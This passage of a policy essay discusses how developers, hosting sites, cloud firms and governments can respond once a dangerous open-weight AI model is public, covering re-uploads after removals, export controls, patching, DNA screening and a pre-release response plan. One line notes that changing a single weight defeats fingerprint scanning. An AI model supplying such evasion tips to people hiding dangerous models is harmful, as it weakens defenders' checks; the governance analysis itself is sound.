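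People can also move models elsewhere. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that recreate real people. Users had been using these models to make sexual images of people without their consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Announcing the ban in advance gave them time to do this, so a site should announce that it is removing a dangerous model only when it does so.

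A site called Pirate Face lists open models as torrents, which let users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. No hosting company can switch off a torrent, but it stops working when nobody shares the file any more, so the site exaggerates when it advertises links that "can never be taken down".

Removing a model still makes it harder to find, which may be enough to stop people with little skill or patience. It also takes the model away from defenders who have not yet downloaded it, while attackers keep the copies they have. Removal is therefore easier to justify for a copy altered for crime than for the original model, which has many honest users.

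### Size, cost and the companies that run models

Downloading a model is only useful to someone who can run it. At half a byte per weight, a model with eight billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on an ordinary laptop. GLM-5.3 Flash needs about 160 gigabytes and Kimi K3 about 1,400, both far more than a normal home computer has. Most people who want to misuse the largest models therefore have to rent computers or find a company that will run them.

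The cost of running a model also limits how many attacks someone can attempt. At AISI's estimated prices, 1,000 long simulated attacks would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 but $1,200 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A well-funded gang could pay either amount, but many more people could afford $1,200.

Inference providers, the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, can stop offering a dangerous model the same day. They can also keep it available with filters and check who their customers are. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes legal obligations that would extend to these providers. Such rules would not protect against people who run the model themselves.

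Cloud companies that rent out whole computers have a harder job, because they usually do not look at what their customers run. They could search for the file fingerprint of a known dangerous model, but a user could evade the search by changing a single weight. Closer inspection would expose the private data of honest customers. Checking the identity of anyone renting a large number of chips is less intrusive and would make anonymous misuse of the biggest models harder.

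The cost of running a model offers less protection as people compress models, chips improve and developers publish smaller models with similar skills. A response that relies on this cost should therefore be treated as temporary.

### What governments can and cannot control

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can still work "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place users have to pass through where a government can intervene. Published weights soon have none, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. Governments have a better chance of controlling the decision to publish, access to hosted models, and the computers needed to run large ones.

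American export rules have so far not covered the decision to publish a model's weights. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted publicly available weights, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the exemption to the difficulty of containing weights after publication, and adds that the government is not enforcing the rule. That difficulty is a good reason not to chase copies, and also a reason to decide whether weights should be released before they are published.

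Just Security argues that requiring an export licence before publication would force developers to check who their users were, which would destroy the main benefit of open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The requirement would also not cover most of the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese. China could impose its own limits, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that the country had not decided how to balance openness against control. President Xi Jinping had called for both in a speech that July.

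Hosted models are easier to stop, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 showed. The US government lifted its controls nearly three weeks later. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) cites this as evidence that such controls are hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards, so the government may have lifted the controls partly because they had achieved their purpose.

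Restricting access to computers may be the most useful option after a model is published. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a bill before Congress that would bring some foreign use of American cloud computers under export law and require more customer checks. The bill could hinder foreign groups that need to rent American chips to run a large model. It would miss criminals in the United States and groups that have their own chips or a foreign supplier. The checks could also drive customers away from American cloud companies.

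Governments can also ban their own agencies and contractors from using a model. A ban can take effect quickly and protects public systems from a model that behaves badly, but it does not stop criminals from using the model to attack those systems. Lawsuits are slower and work only against people a court can identify. The San Francisco City Attorney has sued companies that altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Such a lawsuit can shut down a business and discourage others from doing the same.

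### Protecting the targets

Defenders can protect systems without knowing who has the model. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw with any model. The retest can show which kinds of flaw the model finds and exploits, so that defenders know where to start. Organisations that cannot update quickly can disconnect vulnerable machines from the internet, limit what each account can reach, and keep backups offline.

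Biology has a similar point of defence in the companies that make DNA to order. Many experiments with dangerous viruses or bacteria need this DNA, and the companies can screen each order by comparing it with known hazards and checking the customer. Tse and colleagues cite mandatory DNA screening as an example of preparation that makes a society more resilient. Screening works whichever AI model the customer consulted, if any. It misses orders to companies that don't screen and hazardous sequences that the software doesn't recognise.

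Open models can also strengthen these defences, but Tse and colleagues say the balance depends on whether defences spread faster than attackers gain access to better models.

### Whether a few months is enough to adapt

Some developers and governments hope that defenders can prepare before open models catch up with closed ones, a lag that AISI put at four to seven months for hacking. Thinking Machines says its path to open weights works only if defences improve as quickly as models do.

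There is some evidence that they can. Project Glasswing's members, for example, found thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 became public. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of Anthropic's attempts on known browser flaws. Browser makers usually fix known flaws and send out the fixes automatically, so people with up-to-date browsers would mostly have been safe from those attacks.

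But fixes also have to reach users. Suppose that every two months, half of the computers still vulnerable receive a fix. After four months a quarter would still be exposed, and after seven months about 9%. If their software updated itself within days, almost none would still be exposed by then. The share could be much higher for medical devices and factory equipment, because owners may not be able to turn them off for an update.

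A fix can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks based on Firefox fixes showed. Models like this give defenders less time after each fix, even if the gap between closed and open models stays the same.

Biological defences will probably take longer than seven months if they need new laws, laboratory equipment or agreements between countries. The gap is also of little help to organisations without early access to the closed model. A few months is therefore a reasonable time to allow for software that a few companies control and can update remotely, but too short for most other defences. A developer that relies on adaptation to justify a release should say which defences it expects to be ready, and check that they are ready before releasing the model.

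### Planning the response before release

All of these measures will be slow if people first have to find one another and agree on what to do. Tse and colleagues cite proposals for developers to prepare emergency response plans. A plan for an open-weight model should name someone with the authority to stop downloads, and list contacts at the main hosting sites, inference providers, affected software makers and a government institute. For biological risks, the contacts should also include DNA suppliers.

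The plan also needs a trigger that nobody can reinterpret later. In the running example, the trigger could be 16 or more successes in the 200-attempt retest, or one confirmed attack using the model. The table gives a possible timetable with invented deadlines.

| Time after the trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Same day | The developer suspends the release of related models and asks the tester to confirm the result. |
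| Within two days | The developer privately warns affected software makers, hosting sites and inference providers, and sends them the model's file fingerprints. |
| Within 14 days, or at once if attacks have begun | The developer stops downloads and publishes a warning. Hosting sites remove the listed copies on the same day. |
| Within 30 days | The developer reports which companies and sites acted, and what it will require before publishing another model. |

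The private warning follows the computer security practice of responsible disclosure, in which a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. The warning period must be short here because attackers already have the model, even if they do not yet know what it can do. Waiting 14 days to stop downloads makes sense only when the model has already spread widely. If the developer discovers the danger within hours of release, as Microsoft did with its missed test, it should stop downloads immediately.

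The developer should also publish its rule for later models before the first release, because adopting one will be hardest when a rival is about to overtake it. For example, it could promise not to publish the weights of any model that scores at least as high as the released model on the test that model failed, until outside testers have fine-tuned the new model and defenders have repaired the flaws it exploits. The promise should cover smaller versions and models built on the same base. It should also specify what evidence would end the suspension, or the developer may abandon the suspension as soon as a competitor releases something better.
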